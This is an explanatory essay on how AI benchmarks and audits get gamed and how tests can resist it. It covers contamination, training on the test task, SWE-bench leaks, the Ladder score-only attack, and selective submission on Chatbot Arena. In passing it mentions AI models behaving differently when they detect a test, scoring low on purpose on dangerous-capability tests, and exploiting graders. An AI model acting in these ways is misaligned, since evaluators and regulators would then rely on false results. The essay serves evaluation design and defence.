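# Gaming AI audits: how systems are tuned to pass known tests, and how tests can be designed against it

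## What it means to game an audit

Meta released its Llama 4 language models in 2025 and promoted them with scores on standard tests. Yann LeCun, the company's former chief AI scientist, later told an interviewer that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests (Branford and Kraft, *The Benchmark Trap*, 2026).

Those scores came from an audit, which checks a system and gives a result that other people rely on. The provider is the company or person who builds or offers the system, and the auditor is whoever carries out the check. Sometimes the same company is both. Car emissions tests and public chatbot rankings are audits in this sense. Engineers use the results to find errors, buyers use them to choose a product, and regulators use them to decide whether a product is ready for the market. Branford and Kraft interpret the European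 Union's AI Act to mean that tests of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity determine whether a high-risk system can go on sale.

### What a result stands for

No instrument measures mathematical ability or safety directly, as a ruler measures length, so an auditor picks something observable, such as the share of 500 problems that a model solves, and treats it as evidence of the quality. Psychologists call the soundness of that step construct validity. Branford and Kraft describe a careful process for it, drawn from Wallach and colleagues (2025). The designer starts with a loose idea such as "mathematical ability", which a software engineer and a cognitive scientist will understand differently, and settles on one definition for one purpose before building the test and taking measurements.

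Many test designers don't define the quality they want to measure. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks in which more than half relied on a contested definition or had none, and a little under half had no reported validation. Gaming is harder to establish without a clear definition, because nobody can show that a score has risen more than the quality it is meant to measure.

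A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. The auditor gives the system each task, a grader scores each output, and the scoring rule combines the scores into one figure. The grader can be a program that checks answers against a key, another AI model, or a person. In RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for hateful and toxic language, the grader is an automated service called Perspective, so a model's toxicity score there depends on how Perspective rates its text.

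Anyone can read the items in a public test set and train on them. With a private, or held-out, test set, the auditor withholds the items from providers and the public. With a rotating test, the auditor replaces the items on a schedule or draws a new set each time.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The general problem is older than AI. In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to managing money, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks in several countries had targeted whichever measure of the money supply had shown the steadiest relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a central-banking blog, the breakdown seemed most extreme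 in the measures that the banks had targeted.

The economist Charles Goodhart stated the general lesson at a conference in Sydney that year. He said that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...", in the wording given by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In a later interview, quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he called it "a throwaway line in a speech".

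The version of Goodhart's law that most people quote comes from a study of audits, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper *'Improving ratings'*, which examined the spread of performance reviews through British universities. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* gives her restatement as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Campbell's law describes a second kind of damage. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people base decisions on a quantitative social indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more apt it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was a schooling experiment in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much each pupil's test scores rose.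 The contractors taught the pupils the answers to items on the final test, then argued that they had delivered the agreed goal, a higher score on that one test. Most observers thought this scandalous, but Campbell noted that people were still debating whether the contractors could properly have tutored pupils on similar items from other tests, a question AI developers now face too.

### Four ways a measure comes apart from its goal

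Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that people lump together as Goodhart's law. In their basic model, an auditor (they write "regulator") cares about a quality G but sees only a measure M, and accepts everything that scores above some threshold on M.

In regressional Goodhart, the measured score M equals the true quality G plus noise, so a system with a very high score tends to have been lucky as well as good. If quality and noise are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, the best estimate for a system that scores 10 points above average is that its quality is only 5 points above average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this effect occurs with every inexact measure. An auditor who knows how noisy the test is can still discount scores to allow for it.

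Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds, as with a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. In causal Goodhart, acting on the measure changes its link to the goal. For example, filling a valley with windmills because the wind readings were good may change the wind. In a language model example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a grader may learn to favour length because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for high scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

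Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people began breeding cobras to collect it.

Gaming is mostly of this adversarial kind. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models of it, the auditor measures G plus X, where G is quality and X is everything else that affects the result. The other party learns the measure before choosing what to submit, and chooses things with a high X that also serve its own ends. When the auditor then selects the top results, the auditor is largely selecting for X. On a benchmark, X might be familiarity with the question format or a writing style that the grader favors.

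How much harm comes from optimizing a measure depends on how large the mismatch between goal and measure can get. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that which law holds depends on the tail of the distribution of mismatches. The strong law becomes more likely when very large mismatches are not vanishingly rare.

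### Gaming and the gaming gap

Gaming an audit means acting on knowledge of the test in a way that raises the result more than the quality the test is meant to measure. This does not require a lie or even a plan. Training that rewards a model for its score can lead the model to game the test even if nobody at the provider intended it.

The natural measure of the damage is the gaming gap, the result on the known test minus the result on an unforeseen test built to the same specification. In an invented example, the specification is "repair small faults in Python programs", and two coding tools attempt a public test of 200 tasks and a new one of the same size. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

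| | Known test | Fresh test | Gaming gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A, before tuning | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Tool A, after tuning | 82 | 67 | 15 |
| Tool B | 74 | 73 | 1 |

Tool A's score on the public test rose by 22 points. Seven of those points are real improvement, because they carry over to fresh tasks that nobody could have prepared for. The other 15 are inflation. A buyer who looks only at the public test picks tool A, even though tool B scores higher on the fresh test.

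The 15-point gap does not show that anyone cheated. With 200 tasks in each test, the standard error of tool A's gap is about 4 points, so chance could easily explain a gap of 5 points but not one of 15. The fresh test might be harder than the old one. Tool A's equal scores before tuning count against that here, but auditors often have no such baseline, and statistical tests of a gap have to allow for a difference in difficulty. The test questions may also have leaked into the training data by accident, since providers collect web text in bulk and may have picked up a page that contains them. This inflates the score as much as if an engineer had added the questions deliberately, but nobody acted on knowledge of the test.

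Access to a test does not prove gaming either. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems built by the research organisation Epoch AI, and the two kept their partnership quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Branford and Kraft say that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". The facts they report support a narrower claim, that OpenAI had an opportunity to train on the problems and outsiders had no good way to check whether it did.

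A small gap between the two scores does not prove that the provider didn't game the audit. The second test has to change whatever the provider exploited, and the provider must not have foreseen the change. If tool A had learned a trick that fools the grader, and the auditor wrote 200 new tasks but kept the same grader, both scores would be inflated and the gap would be close to zero. Similarly, new questions asked under the same test conditions will not expose a product that behaves well whenever it detects those conditions.

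Falsifying a result is different from gaming it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which sets the measure without affecting anything that produces it. A gamed result does come from the audit procedure, so an auditor who repeats the procedure on the same system will get it again. LeCun described using different models for different tests, which sounds more like gaming than the falsification his word "fudged" suggests, since each score could be genuine even though no single model produced all of them.

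### Hard cases

A student prepares for a chemistry exam by working through ten years of past papers. Most people would call this diligence, and if the examiner writes new questions each year, it is mostly not gaming under the definition either, because the practice builds skill that the new questions also require. But some of the gain will be skill at taking exams. Manheim and Garrabrant give a similar example: when a teacher trains test-taking in general, pupils' scores on two different tests are likely to become less closely related than before. Whether the student has gamed the exam depends on what the grade is meant to measure. The grade is a fair prediction of the student's result on next year's paper, but it somewhat overstates how well the student understands chemistry. If the examiner reuses questions and the student has memorised the answers, the grade is too high for both purposes.

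Some benchmarks include practice tasks for developers to train on. Using them is not misconduct, but it can still make the score misleading. Suppose practice raises the score by 20 points but raises performance on other tasks of the kind the benchmark represents by only 3. If the developer presents the score as general ability, the definition counts the remaining 17 points as gaming. If the developer claims only that the model does well on this type of task *after practice*, the score is accurate. A model that has practised will also look better than an equally able one that has not, so evaluators comparing them should give both the same preparation or report which one had it.

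An organisation publishes a safety test of 100 harmful prompts, and a developer trains its model to refuse them. If the model now also refuses the same requests in other words or languages, the training has made it safer, which was the purpose of the list. If it refuses 99 of the listed prompts but only 60 of 100 new ones of the same kind, the gaming gap is 39 points, and anyone who relies on the published figure is worse informed than before, even though the developer may have meant well. Such training can also make the model refuse harmless questions that share vocabulary with the list.

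The last case is fixing a fault only under the tested conditions, which requires no familiarity with the test questions. Inspectors test an electric heater only at its highest setting, and the manufacturer fixes an overheating fault at that setting but not at the others. The improvement is real, and the test result is accurate for that setting. It is still gaming if the certificate covers the whole heater and the manufacturer used its knowledge of the test to decide which settings to fix, because buyers will assume the result applies to every setting. A manufacturer that prints "certified at the highest setting only" on the box is not gaming the test.

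### Five routes to an inflated result

Providers can inflate a result in five ways, each of which exploits a different part of the audit. The most familiar is knowing the questions in advance. Test items or their answers, exact or reworded, may end up in a model's training data (contamination), or the provider may train on material chosen to resemble the test but not on the items themselves (training on the test task). Branford and Kraft report a suspicion that developers do the latter for SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks. Another way is to choose which results to submit, which doesn't require knowing the questions. A provider can test many versions and publish the best, or use the scores of earlier submissions to fit the next one to a hidden test set (adaptive overfitting).

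A provider can also comply only where or when someone inspects. The heater is a simple example. A more elaborate one is the defeat device, which detects test conditions and makes the product comply only during tests, as in Volkswagen's diesel cars. An AI model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that someone is testing it, may do something similar even if no engineer designed it to.

Another method is to answer the auditor differently from other users, which is possible wherever the provider can recognise who is asking. Critics have raised this concern about Meta's Ad Library, the company's public archive of advertisements. It is a particular danger in a black-box audit, in which the auditor sees only the system's answers to queries and cannot tell which model produced them. One countermeasure is the verification query, a question for which the auditor already knows the real model's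 answer. The remaining method is to exploit the grader by producing output that earns marks without having the quality the marks are meant to measure, such as long answers for a grader that gives longer answers higher marks. A provider may also want a low score, as on a test of dangerous capability, where a high score could delay a release or bring restrictions.

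## Training on the test and on its near relatives

The material a provider uses to train a model can resemble a test to different degrees. At one extreme, the model has trained on the exact test questions and their answers. At the other, it has never seen a test item but has practised thousands of tasks in the same format. Reworded or translated questions fall in between, as do problems that share a test item's logic but not its text. All of these can raise a score. The less the training material resembles an exact copy, the harder it is to find, and the harder it is to say whether using it was wrong.

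### Exact copies

Developers usually train a language model first on a very large collection of text, much of it from the web (pretraining), and then on a smaller set of chosen examples (fine-tuning). Test items can enter at either stage. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, lists three ways this can happen: through web pages that quote the items, synthetic data built from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include the test portion of a benchmark. Developers can train on test items in any of these ways without intending to.

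A model that has trained on an exact copy of a test can reproduce the answers. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a small version of Meta's Llama 2 on the test items of GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths problems. Its score rose from 14.6% to 100%.

The usual defence is to search the training data for text that matches the test. GPT-3's developers treated any shared run of 13 words as contamination, and GPT-4's used a shared run of 50 characters. The filter in *K2-Horizon* looks for runs of eight words, and it flagged at most 0.026% of the documents in any one data source. Even that low rate could matter, because it would mean 26,000 matches in a collection of 100 million documents, and many benchmarks have only a few hundred items.

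Exact copies sometimes get past the filters. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. In one fine-tuning dataset, they found at least 49.5% of the test set for ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the Olmo team had reported results. The team has since fixed the error. Outsiders cannot run this search on a model whose training data is secret.

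### Rewordings and translations

Text matching fails when a test problem is reworded. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks "lay 16 eggs per day". In a version from Yang and colleagues, they "produce 16 eggs each day", and the rest of the problem is reworded just as lightly. The numbers and the answer stay the same, but a filter that searches for ten matching words in a row finds nothing.

To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues had a language model reword the items of three benchmarks and kept only versions that a text filter missed. They trained models on the reworded items, then tested the models on the originals. The table gives the percentage of items that the 13-billion-parameter models got right.

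| Benchmark | Before | After training on reworded items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 36.0 | 81.1 |

GPT-4, then the leading model, scored 67.0 on HumanEval. Training on Chinese translations of MMLU worked nearly as well (80.9), although a Chinese question shares almost no text with its English original. This training was deliberate and heavy, with 16 passes through the reworded test set for MMLU. A model accidentally trained on one paraphrase would probably gain much less.

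A developer can compare meanings instead of words by using an embedding, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search can then find the training passages nearest to each test item. A strict similarity cut-off misses rewordings, while a loose one flags different questions on the same topic, such as American history. Yang and colleagues therefore used the embedding search only to pick candidates and had a strong language model judge each one. This method found between 8% and 18% of HumanEval in samples of widely used pretraining data. It also found rewordings of 12.8% of HumanEval in CodeAlpaca, a training set that GPT-3.5 had generated, apparently without being asked for test questions.

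Some developers now run checks like this on small datasets. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, about five million possible pairs, by exact text, near-duplicate text and meaning. Checking pretraining data takes far more computation. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two days on eight high-end processors to compute embeddings for 260 gigabytes of text, which covered Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and only 1% of its pretraining data.

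### Problems on the same pattern

A training problem can also have the same solution as a test item without being a rewording of it. Spiesberger and colleagues call such a problem a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. One item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo's training data contains such a function with different variable names and a different method. People write problems like these for tutorials and exercises, and developers have models generate them in bulk. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that fragments of solutions and records of discussions can point a model to the answer even after a filter has removed the question.

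Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates for every problem in MBPP and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. They then tested several developers' published filters on these duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters combined removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

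It is debatable whether all of this counts as contamination. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, so a large collection of code would be expected to include it. The fine-tuning experiments are better evidence of a problem. Spiesberger and colleagues split a benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on both. On MuSR, which tests reasoning over short stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Training on passages that were only similar in topic to the test items had almost no effect. Scores on related benchmarks also stayed mostly flat, which suggests that the model had learned something specific to MuSR.

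That last step is the weakest because the benchmark related to MuSR was so hard that Olmo scored 28%, when guessing would score about 24%. A real improvement in reasoning might not have shown up there.

The researchers estimated that about 4 training items in 10,000 are semantic duplicates of test items. At that lower rate of exposure, synthetic duplicates still raised accuracy on unseen MuSR items by 10 to 11 points. But the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched. The experiment therefore shows how much such exposure can raise scores, but it provides little evidence of how much Olmo's own MuSR score was inflated.

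The gain on the unseen half is worrying for an auditor because holding back part of a benchmark and comparing scores on the two parts would not reveal the gaming here. A fresh test would be more reliable if different people wrote it from the same specification.

### Practising the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies how developers can prepare a model for a benchmark without training on any of its test items, which contamination filters would not detect. A developer might add questions and answers to the pretraining data, rewrite ordinary text to look like an exam, or choose the mix of data that gives the best benchmark scores.

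Researchers disagree about whether this is cheating. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) calls it "biased overtraining" and treats it as a way to deceive the evaluation. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) counts training on a benchmark's training set as a form of leakage. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and set out to measure how much it distorts comparisons.

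Researchers compared 56 base models, which are pretrained but not yet fine-tuned, according to whether they were trained before or after November 2023. At equal training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the newer models led by half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models had gained far more from the fine-tuning, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

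Two further experiments support that explanation. In the first, older models that received the practice outscored untreated older models by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, close to the lead that the newer models had shown. In the second, the researchers changed the format of the questions on two benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. The standard method checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability, without showing it a list of options, and newer models had almost no lead in this format. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, the lead rose to 12.0 and 11.4 points. If the newer models had memorised the questions, they should have led in both formats, so their advantage seems to have been skill at multiple choice.

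The adjustment also changed the rankings. Before it, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the older Pythia models did no better than guessing. With equal practice, all three families scored about the same for a given amount of computing. The measured improvement in scores since November 2023, for a given amount of computing, shrank to about a sixth of what it had been before the adjustment.

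Lack of practice can also hide an ability. Older models scored at chance on MMLU unless their training used at least about 10²² arithmetic operations. After training on 64,000 practice questions, models with less than a twentieth of that computation scored above chance. In an audit, a model may therefore score at chance because it was never trained on the test's format, even if it has the ability being tested.

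### SWE-bench: leaked answers and broken tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and filtered out faulty ones. Scores on it became standard in announcements of new models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting these scores, for two reasons.

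One problem was that models had seen the answers. The bug reports and their repairs are public, and developers train models on the code repositories that contain them. OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over as many as 15 turns. For some problems, all three models could reproduce the original repair or details of the problem statement word for word. Gemini did so from little more than a problem's ID number, and even gave the line numbers of the repair. OpenAI published examples but no count of the affected problems, so readers can't tell from its post how much the leaks raised scores.

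The other reason was that many tests were broken. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. In 59.4% of the problems, the reviewers found serious faults in the tests, the description or both. Some tests rejected correct repairs over details the description never mentioned, such as the name of a new function, and others checked for extra features. For example, one problem's description covered a single bug, but its tests covered three.

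The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. It is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that were hard for a strong model.

Leaked answers and tests that reject correct work make each other worse, even though the first raises scores and the second lowers them. One set of tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 included it, and its written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's later release notes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If about 16% of the problems are close to unsolvable from the description alone, a skilled model with no prior knowledge would reach only about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, so further gains could easily come from memory.

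Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI at first recommended replacing it with SWE-Bench Pro, where the same probing had found fewer and milder leaks. Over eight months, starting before the recommendation, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation, this time because of broken tasks rather than leaks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final call, found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

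The top score of 80.3% means the model passed 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of the passes came on broken tasks. Some tests were too lax and accepted incomplete repairs, but the engineers gave that as the main fault in only about 69 tasks. For the rest, the model must have guessed unstated requirements or known something about the original repair, unless the engineers judged too harshly. OpenAI's figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

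### How many datasets it takes to top a leaderboard

Many leaderboards combine scores from dozens of datasets. This should make them harder to game, because training on one dataset affects only a fraction of the total score. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, worked out how much protection this gives. They treat the leaderboard as an election in which each dataset is a voter that ranks the models, and training on a dataset as bribing that voter to rank the developer's model first. They then calculate how many voters a developer has to bribe to win.

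The answer depends on how the leaderboard combines the scores. In this invented example, the figures are percentages of correct answers, and the developer of model C wants it to rank first.

| | History | Physics | Law | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 82 | 78 | 80 |
| Model B | 76 | 70 | 74 | 73.3 |
| Model C | 70 | 75 | 35 | 60 |

Suppose that training C on a dataset raises its score there to 100 and changes nothing else. C's arithmetic mean is 20 points below A's, a gap of 60 points in total over the three datasets. Training on law alone adds 65 points, which raises C's mean to 81.7 and puts it in first place.

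If the leaderboard uses the mean win rate, the developer needs to train C on two datasets instead of one to overtake A, because a jump from 35 to 100 now counts only as a move from last place to first. A model's win rate on a dataset is the share of models, itself included, that it equals or beats. With three models and no ties, that is 1 for first place, 2/3 for second and 1/3 for third. Before any training, A averages 1.00 and C averages 0.44. Training C on law raises its average to 0.67 and lowers A's to 0.89, so A still leads. Training on either of the other datasets alone would do no better. Once C has trained on history as well, it averages 0.89 and A averages 0.78.

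Gordienko and colleagues calculated this minimum for every model on two real leaderboards. One covers 22 models on MMLU, and the other covers 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. They also tried two other rules. One ranks models by their median score across datasets. The other, pairwise majority, requires the winner to equal or beat each rival on at least half the datasets. The table shows how many datasets the median model needs.

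| | Arithmetic mean | Median score | Pairwise majority | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 16 | 23 | 29 | 44.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) | 13 | 12 | 12 | 22 |

For a typical model, mean win rate is the hardest rule to game. But the main worry is models already near the top, which have less ground to make up. Training on five or fewer MMLU subjects would be enough to bring 14% of the models to the top under the arithmetic mean, and 5% under mean win rate. However, under mean win rate, adding or removing other models can change which one comes first. Partly for this reason, HELM, the project behind the MMLU leaderboard in this study, used the arithmetic mean for its 2025 leaderboard.

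All these numbers are calculated by assuming that training on a dataset gives the model a perfect score on it and puts it first. This assumption favors the developer. The models that Yang and colleagues trained on reworded items scored below 100%, and training on one dataset can lower performance on another. A real developer might therefore need to train on more datasets than the table shows.

The model also errs in the opposite direction by assuming that training on one dataset leaves the scores on all the others unchanged. MMLU's 57 subjects all use the same multiple-choice format, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that training on other questions in that format raises the overall score. Counting bribed voters misses this effect, because a developer who trains on the test task raises scores on many subjects at once.

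Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the cheapest set of datasets to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate. Roughly, this means that no known method solves every such problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This gives auditors little protection, because the result concerns the worst case, and the researchers found exact answers for both real leaderboards with standard optimisation software. A developer also doesn't need the cheapest set, since a slightly larger one wins just as well.

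### When training for the test is improvement

Preparing a model for a test is reasonable, at least when the preparation excludes the test items themselves. If a test covers what users need, a model that has trained for it is a better product. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this preparation to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became a normal way to prepare. The researchers want evaluators to give every model the same practice before comparing them.

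The analogy is incomplete because altitude training made people faster at the race the medal was for, in the city where it was run, but hardly anyone buys a language model to answer multiple-choice questions.

So the defence holds when the test looks like the job. Suppose a law firm wants a model to sort court decisions into fixed categories, and tests it on decisions the model has never seen. Training for that task is building the product, and a higher score means fewer errors for the firm. The defence is much weaker for MMLU, because people read the score as a measure of knowledge, but part of the gain from training is skill with the format. Maths practice for GSM8K probably falls in between.

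How much a higher score matters also depends on how the buyer plans to use the model. If a company will fine-tune a base model on its own data, a lower-scoring model may catch up once both have had the same training. Someone who uses the model as it comes does benefit from its earlier training on test-like tasks, provided those tasks resemble their own.

For public safety prompts, the defence holds only if the refusals carry over to new prompts of the same kind. Yang and colleagues and Spiesberger and colleagues measured ability, not refusals, so their experiments don't show how often this happens. But if refusals behave like the MuSR scores, training on the public list would also raise the score on unpublished prompts from the same collection and do little for prompts from elsewhere. A provider who says that such training made its model safer should therefore show results on prompts written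 by people who did not help create the public list.

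## Repeated and selective submission

A provider allowed to submit more than once can inflate its score without seeing any test items. One way is adaptive overfitting, which works because each score reveals a little about the hidden answers.

### How scores give away the answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described an attack that needs nothing but scores. Suppose a hidden test has 10,000 yes/no questions, and a participant who can't read any of them may submit 1,000 sets of answers. A slightly strengthened version of the attack goes like this:

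1. Choose all 10,000 answers by coin toss, submit them and note the score. Do this 1,000 times.
2. Reverse every answer in each set that scored below 50%. A set that scored 49.4% would have scored 50.6% with its answers reversed.
3. For each question, take the answer that most of the 1,000 sets now give, and submit the result.

The random sets nearly all score between 49% and 51%. After the reversals, the average set is right on 50.4% of the questions. The vote combines the small edges of all 1,000 sets. On a typical question, about 504 of the 1,000 votes are correct, give or take 16, which makes the majority right about 60% of the time. In general, k submissions on n questions give a score of roughly 0.5 + 0.32 × √(k/n), provided k is much smaller than n. On new questions the participant is still guessing, so the true accuracy is 50% and the gaming gap is 10 points. Keeping only the best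 of the 1,000 random sets would have given a score of about 51.6%.

Blum and Hardt's own version discards the sets that score below half instead of reversing them, and would reach about 57% here. They simulated it on 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The final submission scored well above chance on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the other 8,000. Rounding the scores is a weak defence, because the attack still works with errors of up to about 1/√n, or one percentage point on a 10,000-item test. Kaggle, the competition platform whose leaderboard they imitated, rounded to the fifth decimal place.

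Serious developers don't submit coin tosses, but trying hundreds of small changes, keeping those that raise the score and combining them is similar. Some of the changes kept will have raised the score only by luck.

### Reporting less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what the participant learns. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of one point, a participant with a best of 70 who then scores 70.6 still sees 70. In the coin-toss attack, someone who made 1,000 random submissions would usually see only about two different scores, which is far too little information for the vote to work.

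Under the ordinary method, the worst-case error grows with √(k/n). Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which hardly changes as submissions increase. For the 10,000-item example, this bound is about 12 points, ignoring constants, which is too large to be much use. But when they attacked a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, at about one standard error of the difference between two submissions, its scores stayed within the range expected from chance. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition through it, and the rankings barely changed, so honest participants lost almost nothing.

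The Ladder is weaker against someone with several accounts, because each account has its own record of previous scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, a 2015 analysis, found that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed another defence, the reusable holdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The analyst has a training set and asks questions about a hidden one, such as how accurate a model is. If the two sets give nearly the same answer, the system returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that the figure holds up. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden figure with random noise added and counts the question against a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, it stops answering. The analyst can therefore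 ask many questions on which the sets agree, but only a limited number on which they differ. That number grows with the square of the hidden set's size, according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018). The method suits a company guarding against its own overfitting better than an outside audit, because the system needs the training data as well as the test data.

### Picking the luckiest result

Selection inflates a score even if the provider learns nothing from earlier submissions. Suppose a provider enters 27 equally good variants of a model, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score should be about 20 points above the variants' true value. The expected excess is 6 points with two variants, 15 with ten and 25 with a hundred, so most of the inflation comes from the first few tries. The published score is a real measurement, but readers who don't know about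 the other 26 will take it for a typical one.

Real variants differ in quality, so picking the highest scorer also tends to pick a better variant. If true quality varies as much as luck does, the highest scorer of 27 will score about 28 points above the average variant, and about 14 of those points will reflect true quality. The other 14 come from luck and would disappear in a retest on fresh data.

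### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that began at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, says billions of dollars of investment depend on the scores. The organisers calculate them with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength π and sets the probability that model i beats model j at π_i / (π_i + π_j). On the leaderboard's chess-style scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes.

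*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from 2 million of these contests and found that some providers tested many variants privately and published only the score they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and one from the start-up Reka. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. The counts are approximate because the researchers identified anonymous models by asking each one who had made it. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the contests.

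To measure the effect of chance, the researchers entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a provider allowed to keep the higher score benefits from that noise.

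The two sides disagree widely about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues' simulation doesn't settle the question, because they give a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena points out that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores themselves, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. LMArena's figure is plausible if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes on evenly matched models, scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 50 should come out about 14 points too high. With 1,200 votes, the standard deviation is about 10 points, roughly the uncertainty in the scores of Cohere's identical copies, and the best of 27 gains 20 points.

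LMArena also argues that the bias fades as new votes come in. If a model's score was 12 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 would cut the excess to about 6. But the announcement and the press coverage come at launch, before most of those votes are cast. If a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena planned to label the released model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. A provider that tests exactly ten would avoid the label and still gain about three-quarters as much from luck as one that tests 27. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score and limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. Publishing every score would at least let readers discount for the number of attempts.

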